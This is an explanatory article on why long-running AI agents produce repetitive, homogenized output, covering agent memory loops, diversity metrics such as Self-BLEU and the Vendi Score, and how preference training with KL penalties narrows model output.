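# Can Broadening an AI Agent's Information Diet Counteract Repetitive, Homogenized Output?

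## Why might a long-running agent repeat itself, and what is its information diet?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading inputs, acting or writing, and storing records for later steps. Some agents now run for weeks or months with little supervision, posting on social networks or hosting radio stations. The people who run them often complain that their agents return to the same few ideas and come to resemble other people's agents.

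An agent's information diet is everything it reads from outside itself while it runs, including documents, search results, feeds, and messages from people and other agents. A broader diet could give the agent more to write about, but whether that makes its output less repetitive depends on the cause of the repetition. Training may have narrowed what the underlying model produces, the agent may be imitating its own earlier output, or its sources may be too narrow or too often machine-written.

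### How a language model generates text

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word. For example, after "So long and thanks for", it gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program picks one word at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the phrase and runs the model again. Once "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises from 0.33 to 0.77, so the model's own output affects what comes next even within a single sentence.

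Actual models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole text:

P(text | context) = P(token 1 | context) × P(token 2 | context, token 1) × …

A language model defines a probability distribution over texts given a context, which is the text it receives at one step. Because the model's output is sampled from this distribution, the same context can produce different texts. How much they differ depends on how widely the model spreads its probability. If one metaphor has a 90% probability, about ninety of a hundred attempts will produce it.

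Users can adjust the spread with a setting called temperature. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that a low temperature amplifies likely tokens and suppresses unlikely ones. A temperature of 0.5, for example, squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the textbook illustration, this would raise "all" from 0.44 to about 0.58 and lower "that" from 0.08 to about 0.02. A high temperature flattens the distribution. Either way, the setting only reshapes the model's existing probabilities and doesn't give it new material to write about.

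### One cycle of an agent

*Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from the AI company Anthropic, describes agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool might be a search engine, a feed reader or a button that publishes a post. An agent that runs for weeks produces far more text than its context can hold, so most long-running agents need a memory system, software that stores records of the agent's past and selects some of them for the context.

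Selecting those records is called retrieval, and it often relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, notes that a store of embeddings can find the most similar record but cannot tell what caused what. The survey reduces the agent's cycle to two functions, which in words are roughly:

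action = model(input, retrieved memory, goals)

new memory = update(old memory, input, action, feedback, reward)

The action appears in both lines, so what the agent writes today goes into its memory, which affects what it writes tomorrow.

A hypothetical agent publishes a daily post about city life. Its owner has given it five feeds: a transport news site, two planning blogs, a city council's press releases and a discussion forum. Each morning the agent reads the new items. The memory system then finds the five earlier posts whose embeddings are closest to those of the new items and copies them into the context. The model generates a new post, and the software publishes it and stores a copy where the next morning's search can find it.

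On the third day, one of the feeds carries a story about a bridge inspection, and the agent writes about the unseen work of maintenance. The next day's main item is about late trams. The bridge post is the nearest record in memory, so it enters the context, and the agent writes about neglected upkeep in the tram post as well. Memory now holds two posts about maintenance. By the sixth week, the agent has also turned a library opening and a street festival into lessons about maintenance, and the owner has begun to notice the repetition.

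Owners of real agents report similar repetition. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) interviewed eleven people with agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The same researchers measured a narrowing of output there over weeks. One owner had focused his agent on food affordability and found it "always responding to the same stuff", so he widened its scope to finance. Another described a period when his agent gave "identical replies" to different posts. These accounts describe the repetition but are weak evidence of its cause, because an owner sees the posts and usually cannot tell whether the model, the memory or the reading material made them similar.

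### What "the same" can mean

The city agent's drift is repetition by one agent over time. Its outputs differ little from each other, which is called low within-agent diversity. A more extreme case comes from the startup Andon Labs, which gave each of four AI models a radio station to run for six months. According to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came to use the catchphrase "Stay in the manifest" 229 times a day. The phrase appeared in 99 percent of its broadcasts for 84 days in a row. Grok, xAI's model, repeated one weather message every three minutes, also for 84 days.

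Separate runs of the same agent can also resemble each other. Suppose the owner started a hundred copies of the city agent on the same morning, each with an empty memory. The copies would have no earlier posts to imitate, so any similarity among their first posts must come from the model, the instructions or the day's news. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, ran a comparable test on models outside any agent loop. They sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and compared the embeddings. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where identical texts would score 1.

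Resemblance between different agents or models is a separate matter, measured by between-agent distinctiveness, or how far one agent's outputs lie from those of other agents. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, the most common answer was that time is a river. Two versions of the Qwen model produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the similarity scores overstate how alike the answers are, since answers to one prompt share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. In their own test, however, the river metaphor still appeared in 80.5% of 750 responses from 15 more recent models.

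An agent can be repetitive without resembling its peers. The four radio stations began with the same prompt and the same $20 budget, but the one run by Anthropic's Claude took up protest songs and labor rights, while the one run by OpenAI's GPT broadcast slow prose that resembled short stories. An agent can also vary its own output and still resemble its peers. On Moltbook, Lai and colleagues found that more than a third of the agents in the top fifth for within-agent diversity were outside the top fifth for between-agent distinctiveness. A remedy could therefore make each agent more varied but the group more alike, for example if every owner subscribed to the same hundred excellent feeds.

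Some of this sameness is appropriate. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) sort requests into eight types by what would count as a useful difference between two answers. Someone who asks for the largest Spanish-speaking country wants the same answer every time. The number of divisors of 196 should not change either, though the method of finding it can. But a stock answer makes the model less useful when someone asks for a riddle or a Mother's Day gift idea. The researchers warn that a model pushed toward variety on an encyclopedic question might misrepresent historical events. For the city agent, the date of a bridge closure should stay the same from post to post, and only the recurring moral is a problem.

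Some owners want consistency from the agent as a whole. One owner whom Lai and colleagues interviewed wanted agents to do things "as similarly as possible each time" to avoid unpleasant surprises. In their survey of 53 owners, 61.1% of those with less varied agents counted accuracy and reliability among the main qualities by which they judged the agent, compared with 37.1% of those with more varied ones. With so few respondents, that gap could be due to chance. Still, an agent with a low diversity score may sometimes be doing what its owner asked.

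### Three candidate causes

Training affects the cycle when the model generates text. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token across a very large amount of text. Post-training then uses example answers and people's preferences to make the model helpful and safe. Both stages set the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its probabilities. The hypothesis is that training, and post-training in particular, concentrates probability on a few typical answers when many would be acceptable, an effect known as mode collapse. Under this hypothesis, the maintenance theme is the model's stock response to news about cities and would appear even on the first day, with an empty memory. Training could also explain why different companies' models resemble each other. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data pipelines or contamination from machine-written training data as possible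 causes, but they leave the question open because developers keep the details private.

An agent's earlier output re-enters its context through storage and retrieval. Generating new output from that context is called self-conditioning, and the city agent does it every morning. Its behavior changes from one day to the next without any change in the model's weights, because a memory system acts through what it retrieves into the context (*Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, 2026). *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to treat self-conditioning as a separate cause of repetition. In that study, models conversed for up to 1,000 rounds with fixed weights and no outside material. Their vocabulary kept growing while the range of meanings stayed narrow, and a single model that read only its own output leveled off in a similar way. However,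 every model had already been trained, so training may have made them prone to the loop.

Memory can also reduce repetition. An agent with no record of yesterday's post can't know to avoid writing it again. Du cites an experiment with a simulated town of AI characters, in which researchers removed the component that let the characters reflect on their experiences. Within 48 simulated hours, the characters went from making coherent plans to giving repetitive responses. Since having a memory may itself help, the hypothesis about an agent's past has to be about which records the agent retrieves and how the model uses them.

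An agent can also repeat itself because its sources are narrow. If the two planning blogs comment on the transport site's stories and the forum discusses the blogs, the five feeds provide little more than one would. Even a model with a broad distribution and no memory would then have few subjects to choose from. One Moltbook owner said, "A narrow seed gives you a monoculture". His remedy was more material, with more disagreement in it. Text written by other models may bring their habits into the context, so a long list of machine-written feeds could look varied and still offer the same few ideas. When the agent picks its own search terms, the model's habits and the agent's memory also influence what it reads.

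### What a broader diet could be expected to change

If narrow sources are causing the agent to repeat itself, the owner could address the cause directly by replacing the five feeds with fifty, including foreign newspapers, court records and a botany journal.

The effect on self-conditioning is less certain. If the context used to hold 3,000 tokens of old posts and 1,000 tokens of news, raising the news to 6,000 tokens cuts the share of the agent's own writing from three-quarters to one-third. That might weaken the old posts' influence, but even a small share of the context can have a large effect. A similarity search will also still retrieve the old post closest to each new item, even if the two have little in common, so an article about grafting fruit trees may well bring back the post about the bridge inspection.

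New reading changes the model's context, and therefore the probabilities it computes, but not the weights that determine how it computes them. If the model draws a lesson about maintenance from almost any story, fifty feeds give it more occasions to draw the same lesson. The output could still improve a good deal, because a model with a strong default response to a bare request may depart from it when given an unusual document. Researchers can measure how much of the variety in the input reaches the output.

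The working hypothesis is that broader input corrects for narrow sources, may weaken the influence of the agent's past, and does not change the effect of training. Simple changes to the city agent would help tell these causes apart. If its posts become varied again when the owner clears the memory but keeps the five feeds, the agent's own past was probably responsible. If fresh copies with empty memories and unrelated feeds write about maintenance in their first posts, the cause is probably the model or standing instructions that all the copies share. If the posts broaden as soon as the feeds do, with the memory intact, the old feeds were the constraint. A real agent may give a mixed result, because narrow feeds lead to similar posts, which fill the memory, and the agent may then choose searches that take it back to the same kind of source.

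## How is sameness in output measured, and which measures mislead?

An owner who clears the city agent's memory or replaces its feeds can read a few weeks of its posts to tell whether they have become more varied. Researchers who compare thousands of agents need formulas, and different formulas can give conflicting results for the same text.

### Variety of wording

The simplest measures count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Distinct-n divides the number of different n-grams in a set of outputs by the total:

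distinct-n = different n-grams / all n-grams

Distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences in a text divided by the total number of two-word sequences. "The tram is late" and "the tram is full" contain six such sequences, four of them different, so their distinct-2 is 4/6, or 0.67. Li, Galley and colleagues introduced the measure in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015). They wanted chatbots to stop answering "I don't know" to almost everything.

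Long texts score lower on distinct-n than short ones because common words recur. Expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) corrects for this by dividing the number of different n-grams in a text by the number expected from random draws. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gives the expected number as V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C), where C is the number of n-grams in the text and V is the number of possible n-grams.

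Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, a score for machine translation that checks how many of a text's n-grams also occur in reference texts. Each of the k outputs takes a turn as the text, with all the others as references:

Self-BLEU = (1/k) × Σ BLEU(output i, the other outputs)

A high Self-BLEU score means repetition, but the score depends heavily on the length of the n-grams, the runs of words being compared. In *Texygen* (2018), the benchmark that introduced Self-BLEU, a model called SeqGAN scored 0.950 with runs of up to two words and 0.489 with runs of up to five.

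Neither measure detects a paraphrase. "Maintenance is invisible until it fails" and "Nobody notices upkeep before something breaks" share no words, so distinct-1 is a perfect 1, though a reader would learn nothing new from the second sentence. Language models are very good at this kind of rewording. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that a model's stories varied more in wording but less in meaning after post-training. Kong and colleagues found the same split in conversing models, so a growing vocabulary is poor evidence that an agent is expressing more ideas.

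### Distances between meanings

Embeddings allow a comparison of meanings. The usual distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which gives 0 for identical texts and about 1 for unrelated ones. Mean pairwise distance averages this over all pairs of n outputs:

mean pairwise distance = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ d(i, j), summed over all pairs

If three of four posts are identical and the fourth is unrelated, the three pairs that include the fourth have a distance of 1 and the other three pairs have a distance of 0, so the mean pairwise distance is 0.5.

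The mean distance between pairs of posts is easy to understand, but it levels off quickly as the number of themes grows. If a large number of posts divide evenly among k unrelated themes, two posts picked at random differ in theme with probability 1 − 1/k. The mean distance is then 0.90 for ten themes and 0.99 for a hundred, so having ten times as many themes raises it by only 0.09.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding measures on datasets whose order from least to most diverse they already knew. In one series the number of topics rose, in another the items spread more evenly over the topics, and in a third the topics lay further apart. Mean pairwise distance did well on simulated data, but on sentences from Wikipedia its average correlation with the correct order dropped to about half, and the researchers advise against using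 it. The best measure overall, which they call Graph Entropy, reached 0.88 on the Wikipedia sentences. Mean pairwise distance also responded weakly to the number of topics with two of the embedding models and reasonably well with another, so two studies that both report "embedding distance" may not be comparable if they use different models.

The Vendi Score, which reached 0.77 in the same test, estimates how many different outputs a set effectively contains. *The Vendi Score* (2022) takes the idea from ecology, where researchers count species in a similar way. The calculation starts from an n × n table K that holds the similarity of every pair of outputs. Dividing the table by n and computing its eigenvalues gives a list of numbers λ that sum to 1. Roughly, each eigenvalue is the share of the outputs that lies along one independent direction of meaning. The score is the exponential of their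 entropy:

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

For the four posts above, the three identical ones form a block with eigenvalue 3/4, and the unrelated one contributes 1/4. The entropy is −(0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25) = 0.562, so the score is exp(0.562), or about 1.75. This is slightly less than two, the number of different posts, because one of them appears three times. The score runs from 1, when all outputs are identical, to n, when all are unrelated. Because the maximum rises with the number of outputs, Kong and colleagues divide the score by the sample size before comparing sets.

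### Counting ideas

Instead of averaging distances, a researcher can sort outputs into groups that amount to the same thing for a reader. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, call two outputs functionally equivalent if a user who has seen one would gain nothing from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names belong to one class. One of the benchmark's two measures, distinct_k, is the number of classes among k samples that a model generates independently for the same prompt. (Despite the name, it has nothing to do with distinct-n.)

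The researchers labeled 1,100 pairs of outputs by hand and trained a small classifier on 1,000 of them to sort outputs automatically. The program compares each new output with one random member of each existing class and starts a new class if nothing matches. The classifier's accuracy on the remaining 100 pairs was 79% according to the paper's main text and 71% according to its appendix. Small differences in the class count are hard to trust because the classifier misjudges at least a fifth of the pairs.

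A class count also ignores how evenly the outputs spread. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemBubble*, therefore add the entropy of the classes, where p is the share of outputs in each class:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Suppose ten runs of the city agent on one article produce seven posts about maintenance, two about cost and one about noise. The class count is 3 and the entropy is 1.16 bits. If the posts had split four, three and three, the count would still be 3, but the entropy would be 1.57 bits. The highest possible entropy for ten posts is 3.32 bits, when each post is in a different class.

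Applied to sets of four outputs, the measures compare as follows.

| Four outputs | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi Score | Classes | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three identical, one unrelated | 0.50 | 1.75 | 2 | 0.81 |
| Two identical pairs | 0.67 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All unrelated | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

When any two outputs are either identical or completely unrelated, as in the table, the Vendi Score equals 2 to the power of the class entropy. Real texts are usually partly similar, so the Vendi Score depends on how the embedding model measures that similarity, and the class entropy depends on how the classifier or judge sorts the texts into classes.

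### Agreement with human judgment

Human judgment is still the standard for these measures. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) asked people to write sets of sentences with either high or low diversity of content, then tested which measures could tell the sets apart. Measures that used neural networks did better than n-gram counts, and human raters did much better than both.

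In a more recent comparison by Jain and colleagues, eleven people labeled 105 pairs of responses as the same or meaningfully different. Vocabulary diversity correlated with the majority verdict at 0.63, the NoveltyBench classifier at 0.60 and embedding distance at 0.78. Language models did best, at 0.90 to 0.94, when their instructions specified what kind of difference mattered for the task, such as a different solution strategy for a practical problem or a different viewpoint for a request for advice.

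That result supports deciding what should vary before measuring anything, though it rests on only 15 pairs per type of task. For creative writing, the instructed judges ranged from 0.67 to 0.87, while embedding distance reached 0.79, so the judges' advantage there is doubtful. People also agreed least with each other about creative writing, which limits how closely any automatic measure can match their opinions. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) similarly reports that human raters agreed less about the diversity of stories than about their quality.

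### Measuring an agent over weeks

An agent that runs for weeks produces a stream of posts on changing subjects, with no fixed prompt to sample from. For their study of Moltbook, Lai and colleagues grouped each agent's posts and comments by week and scaled every embedding to length 1. If R is the length of the average of an agent's n embeddings in a week, its within-agent diversity is:

D_within = 1 − (nR² − 1)/(n − 1)

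When all the embeddings point the same way, R is 1 and the diversity is 0. When they point in different directions, they partly cancel out, and R shrinks. The formula is mean pairwise distance in another form. The squared length of the sum of the embeddings is n²R², which also equals n plus the sum of the cosines of all n(n − 1) ordered pairs. The average cosine is therefore (nR² − 1)/(n − 1), and subtracting it from 1 gives the average distance. For the four posts used earlier, R² is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, and the formula again gives 0.5. The formula is much faster to compute for a large platform, but it has the same weakness of levelling off as themes multiply.

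For between-agent distinctiveness, Lai and colleagues find the five closest texts by five different other agents in the same week and average the distances:

D_peers = 1/(5n) × Σ d(x, y), over each output x and its five nearest neighbors y

D_within depends on the distances among an agent's own posts, and D_peers depends on how close other agents' posts are to them. An agent that posts about astrology on Monday, tax law on Tuesday and bread on Wednesday has a high D_within, but its D_peers is low if a dozen other agents post nearly the same thing about each subject. An agent that writes only about the signal boxes of one disused railway line has a low D_within and a high D_peers, because its posts are close to each other and far from everyone else's.

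As more agents join a platform, any post's nearest neighbor tends to be closer because there are more posts to compare it with. Lai and colleagues adjust for changes in activity by converting each weekly score to a percentile rank among the agents active that week. But an agent's rank can stay the same while every agent's output narrows.

Kong and colleagues measure how far a conversation has drifted by comparing the embedding of each ten-round stretch with that of the opening stretch. This distance can be large even when breadth is small. If the city agent abandons transport in its fourth week and then writes only about roses, it ends up far from where it began, yet each week's posts are as alike as before. An agent that covers twenty subjects every week may stay close to its starting point, because the average of those subjects barely moves. Kong and colleagues therefore also compute the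 Vendi Score of the separate utterances within each stretch.

### Nonsense and wrong answers

Random strings of words would score well on almost every measure discussed so far. Kong and colleagues found a real example when they trained models with a reward for diversity. Of their remedies, only this one reliably increased the distance between separate runs, but the transcripts showed that the runs had broken down into repetitive, often nonsensical sequences. The runs were far apart because each one repeated a different sequence.

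Errors can have the same effect in text that looks normal. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks and sampled 32 programs for each. By embedding distance, a base model, which has had no post-training, looked the most diverse, although very few of its programs worked. The researchers therefore count only valid programs, meaning those that run on every test input without an error and return a result. Two valid programs have the same meaning if they give the same outputs on all the tests. One version of their measure, effective semantic diversity, is:

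effective diversity = different valid outputs / all outputs

If 20 of 32 programs crash and the other 12 behave in six different ways, the score is 6/32, or 0.19. The researchers also use a pairwise version, which counts a working program and a broken one as different, so broken programs can raise the score. For example, two copies of one working program plus two broken programs score the same as four working programs that behave in two different ways.

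Models trained on human preferences scored higher than base models on effective diversity. Their valid programs were more repetitive than those from models that had only learned from example answers, but they produced so many more valid programs that the total variety was higher. Whether post-training reduces diversity therefore depends partly on whether the measure counts failures. To account for this, Karouzos and colleagues compute embedding distance twice, once over all answers and once over correct answers only, and treat the gap as variety that came from errors.

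The other NoveltyBench measure, utility_k, combines novelty and quality in a single score. It models a user who looks at outputs one at a time and asks for another with probability p, set at 0.8:

utility_k = (1 − p)/(1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) × new_i × u_i

Here u_i is the quality of output i on a scale from 1 to 10, and new_i is 1 if its class has not appeared before and 0 otherwise. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, averaged 6.74 distinct classes in ten samples, compared with 2.88 for GPT-4o, but its utility was lower, at 2.81 compared with 3.27.

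*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found that diversity measures based on content stayed accurate on low-quality sentences, while those based on wording did not. But even an accurate diversity score can't show whether varied posts are worth reading. Blog posts have no test suite, so someone has to judge their quality. Language models are cheap judges, but they are biased. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a model's ratings of stories differed from people's on all 11 dimensions of creativity and strongly favored stories written by AI, even though nothing in the texts identified the source. An owner who used such a judge to compare the agent with human columnists could overrate the agent.

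### New subjects with the same point

The most serious problem in testing a broader information diet is that new reading raises the usual diversity scores almost automatically, because embeddings respond strongly to subject matter. Lai and colleagues note that their distances reflect topic, genre, length and typical model phrasing as well as novelty of meaning. If the city agent starts reading about botany and court cases, its posts will mention plants and judges, and their embeddings will move apart, even if every post still ends by discussing the unseen work of maintenance.

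A simplified calculation illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose the similarity of two posts is a weighted average, 70% similarity of subject and 30% similarity of argument. With the old feeds, subject similarity is 0.8 and the arguments are identical, so the posts have a similarity of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.86 and a distance of 0.14. The new feeds lower subject similarity to 0.2 but leave the arguments identical. The distance rises to 0.56, four times as much, and the Vendi Score of five such posts rises from about 1.7 to 3.7. The weights are invented, and real embeddings do not separate subject from argument so neatly, but any measure that mixes the two will register more diversity when only the subjects become more varied.

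Choosing a better embedding measure does not solve the problem. Su and colleagues used the Wikipedia topic of each sentence as a stand-in for its meaning, so the measures that did best in their test are those most responsive to a change of topic. A change of topic can also raise class counts, because a reader of a post about trams could well gain something from a post about roses. NoveltyBench avoids this by comparing only answers to the same prompt.

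Whether the new subjects are an improvement depends on what the owner wants. Wider coverage may satisfy someone who runs a news digest. But the complaint about the city agent was that it kept drawing the same lesson, and a higher embedding distance is not evidence that it has stopped.

### Controls

The most direct control is to keep the subject constant. Before changing the feeds, the owner could set aside twenty articles and have the agent write a post about each. After a month with the new feeds, the agent would write about the same twenty articles again, using the memory it has by then. If the second set of posts contains a wider range of arguments, new subjects in that day's reading can't be the reason. The owner would have to keep the first set of posts out of the agent's memory, or the agent might copy them or deliberately avoid them.

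Another approach removes the subject matter before comparing outputs. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) did this for math questions that one model writes to train another. The standard method penalized questions with overlapping wording. As training went on, the penalty fell even though the questions increasingly required the same reasoning. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits can require the same steps as one about cars and wheels. The researchers had a model translate each question into a short program with generic variable names, then compared the programs' embeddings.

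For blog posts, the equivalent would be a one-sentence summary of the argument with the particulars removed, such as "people overlook the work that keeps a thing going". The bridge post and the rose post would then have nearly identical summaries. The model that writes the summaries may have stock phrases of its own, which would make different arguments look alike. Running human columns through the same procedure would show how much variety the procedure removes.

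Repeated sampling on one input measures how much an agent's output varies when its reading stays the same. This means saving a copy of the agent's memory, running the agent ten times on one article and restoring the copy before each run. Otherwise, the agent could remember its earlier answers and avoid repeating them. Zhang and colleagues found that three leading models gave far fewer distinct answers than eight people when each answer was independent, but roughly matched the people when the models could see their earlier answers and had to give a different one. An agent that scores low on this test is not necessarily repetitive, because it could respond to each article in one predictable way and still make a different argument every day.

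Human baselines help show what a score means if the people and the agents had comparable material. Kong and colleagues compared their model conversations with Reddit discussions on the same topics, cut to the same length, and found that the human discussions covered a wider range of meanings. The eight people in NoveltyBench were the researchers, all from one institution, so their answers probably varied less than a wider public's would. The size of the human baseline also matters. As Zhang and colleagues point out, someone who recommends a car will probably recommend the same one when asked again, while a group will name many. A fair test would therefore compare the city agent with one columnist writing about the same news for six weeks, and a hundred city agents with a hundred such columnists.

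## How does training narrow what a model says?

Post-training usually happens in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns to produce the kind of answer people prefer. The mathematics of preference training is well understood and shows how a model can lose variety even when the training works as intended.

### The distribution that preference training aims for

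In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. The language model then trains to write answers with high scores. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that maximizing the score alone turns the model into a degenerate distribution, in the extreme case a single answer that it gives every time. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

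objective = average of r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is a complete answer and r(y) is its reward. π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), is 0 when the two distributions match and grows as they differ more. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The probabilities and rewards also depend on the context, which the formulas leave out.

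The distribution that maximizes the objective is:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this formula for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. When this replaces r(y) in the objective, π_ref cancels out:

objective = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is fixed and the KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. Preference training therefore pulls the model toward one target distribution, the reference distribution reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

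GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examined what this target looks like. They argue that under common settings it is concentrated on very few answers, so collapse is the result of successful training and not a malfunction. Their main tool is the ratio between the probabilities of two answers, in which Z cancels:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

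If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and one scores 0.1 higher, the higher-scoring answer becomes 1.1 times as likely as the other when β is 1. The factor is 2.7 when β is 0.1, about 22,000 when it is 0.01, and more than 10⁴³ when it is 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value.

A gap of 0.1 may not even reflect a real difference in quality. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Reward models' scores agreed less well with the average human ratings among answers that people rated about equally good. If a reward model happens to score one such answer slightly higher than another, a small β makes the trained model strongly favor that answer.

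A larger β keeps more variety, but no single setting keeps all the good answers likely. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, a common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a reference probability of about 0.017, while a rarer answer has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of about 0.0026. The two are equally likely in the target when β is 0.132. At 0.15, the common answer is 1.3 times as likely as the rarer one. At 0.10, the rarer one is 1.8 times as likely as the common one, and at 0.01 it is about ten billion times as likely. Another pair of answers would be equally likely at a different β.

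Math and coding tasks often give every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0. The formula then predicts that the relative probabilities of two correct answers stay as they were in the reference model, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by rewarding a small model equally for printing 1 or 2. In all but one of the ordinary training runs, the model ended up printing only one number, in most cases the 1 it had favored at the start. This is a bigger loss of variety than the formula predicts. One plausible reason is that an equal reward does not correct a run that has drifted toward one number.

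*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same optimum, arguing that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse because an exponential is never zero, so every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability. The two papers define collapse differently. An agent that writes a few hundred posts will almost certainly never produce an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³.

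### Majority opinions

When raters disagree, preference training exaggerates the majority's preference. RLHF usually assumes that log(p/(1 − p)) = r(y₁) − r(y₂), where p is the share of raters who prefer y₁ to y₂ and r is the reward. If the reference model gives both answers the same probability, the target ratio of y₁'s probability to y₂'s is (p/(1 − p)) raised to the power 1/β.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) works through a case in which 80% of raters prefer one answer, which is odds of 4 to 1. Training raises those odds to the power 1/β. When β is 0.1, they become about a million to one, so the trained model would give the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. The paper reports that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. Even at 0.1, a 55–45 split becomes 88–12.

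The same effect applies to trivial choices. Even if people only slightly prefer one synonym to another, the target distribution gives the preferred one most of the probability. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on preference pairs and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, it kept reusing the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship.

Some of this sharpening is useful. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the data Slocum and colleagues used, and much of that disagreement was probably noise. Following the majority removes individual mistakes, but also minority tastes.

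Researchers disagree about which part of the objective narrows a model's output. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the reward term and treats the penalty as a restraint on it. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the target depends only on the reward divided by β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Slocum and colleagues also object that the penalty combines a bonus for variety with a pull toward answers the reference model already favors. Because β controls both, raising it to get more variety also strengthens the pull toward those answers.

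### A preference for the familiar

Raters may also share a preference for text that sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They point to research in psychology which found that people tend to like what they have met before and to judge easily read text as truer and better. (The title refers to a prompting remedy that the researchers propose.) Leaving out a noise term, they write the reward as:

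r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

The first term is how well the answer serves the task. In the second, the answer's log-probability under the base model stands in for familiarity, and α is the weight that raters give it. In the formula for the optimum, the exponential of (α/β) log π_ref(y) is π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. It multiplies the π_ref(y) that is already there:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

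The symbol ∝ means that the two sides are equal once the probabilities have been rescaled to sum to 1.

Suppose the city agent could draw four equally good lessons from an article about late trams. Its base model gives maintenance a probability of 0.4, cost 0.3, fairness 0.2 and noise 0.1. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 3. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.64, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01. The entropy falls from 1.85 to 1.28 bits, and the chance that two independent posts draw the same lesson rises from 30% to 49%. Maintenance gains only because it was already the most common lesson. A different article would change the starting probabilities, but the exponent would still be 3.

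To test for the bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model they used to measure typicality.

This is good evidence that raters favor typical text, but it doesn't establish that familiarity is the reason. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organization, and clear writing may also be more predictable. The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula with a β from another study, because *Verbalized Sampling* measured typicality per token and the effect of α depends on the scale of the reward.

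### Where one family of models lost its variety

The formulas describe where preference training would end if it ran perfectly. Early measurements of real models also suggested that RLHF narrows output. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues found that it made summaries more alike, both when a model summarized one text several times and when it summarized different texts. Later researchers attributed the narrowing to other stages of training, but Karouzos and colleagues point out that this later work had not separated the effect of the training method from that of the data.

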